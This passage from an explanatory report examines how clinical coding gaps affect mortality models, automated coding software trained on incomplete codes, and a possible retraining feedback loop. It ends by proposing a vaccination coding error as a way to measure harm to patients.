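Careful researchers try to allow for changes in coding. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* includes a check that lets the link between each coded illness and death vary by year. If coders start recording milder kidney disease, for example, the model can give that code less weight in later years. This helps with changes over time, but it can't add patients whom coders never recorded.

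Some conditions go uncounted because nobody codes them. Del-Pinto and colleagues point out that English hospitals record most outpatient diagnoses only in letters, so the country has no national data on which diseases its outpatients have. Special audits fill some of the gaps, but staff have to enter the same data twice. Even imperfect software could be an improvement, since the alternative is usually no code. The evidence of undercounting is strong because researchers have compared codes with records directly, but nobody has traced the effect of undercounting on a budget decision and then on patients.

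### Software that learns from codes

Some programs use a patient's past codes to predict future illness or death. Mortality models work in a similar way, and the Princess Royal's expected deaths fell when its coders recorded fewer diagnoses. If a hospital used such a program to choose patients for follow-up calls, the invented patient could miss a call because of a missing kidney injury code. This is an inference, since none of the studies described here tested such a program in use. A program that also read laboratory results would depend less on the codes.

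Coding models can learn to omit the same codes that coders omit, as the Danish model probably did with self-harm. Models trained on MIMIC-III are likely to learn similar gaps, and Venkatesh and colleagues note that more than half of the available codes never appear in that dataset.

A loop could follow. Coders who rely on the model would omit the same conditions, and engineers would train the next version on the coders' new work. Let p be the share of reportable conditions in the training codes, m the model's success in reproducing those codes, and b the share of the model's omissions that coders find for themselves. If coders accept every correct suggestion, the next set of codes contains

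p_next = m × p + (1 − m × p) × b

Suppose the training data contain 80% of patients' conditions (p = 0.80) and the model suggests 90% of those (m = 0.90), or 72% of all conditions. If coders find half of the rest, the next training set contains 86%, and coding improves with each round. If they find only a fifth, it contains 77.6%, and repeated retraining lowers the share towards 71%. With these invented numbers, coders have to find about 29% of what the model misses to keep the data as complete as before. This calculation ignores false codes, which could build up in the same way.

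Researchers have observed only parts of this loop. The Danish results cover the first step. In the Kaohsiung trial, the codes used to score the models came partly from coders who had already seen a model's suggestions. None of these researchers followed a model through repeated retraining, so there is no evidence yet that the errors grow or shrink.

### Measured harm to patients

None of the studies described here links a coding error, by a person or a machine, to measured harm to a patient. Other studies may have found such a link, but it would be hard to detect because a wrong code usually affects care only after several other people have acted on it, and the patients affected may never learn of the error.

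The vaccination mistake offers an unusually good chance to look for harm to patients, because the false codes are identifiable, they came from a menu slip unrelated to the patients' health, and the possible harm is specific. Researchers could compare RSV hospital admissions among people whose false code stopped their reminders with admissions among people of the same age who received the same invitation and were coded correctly. A difference would give an estimate of the harm from a wrong code.
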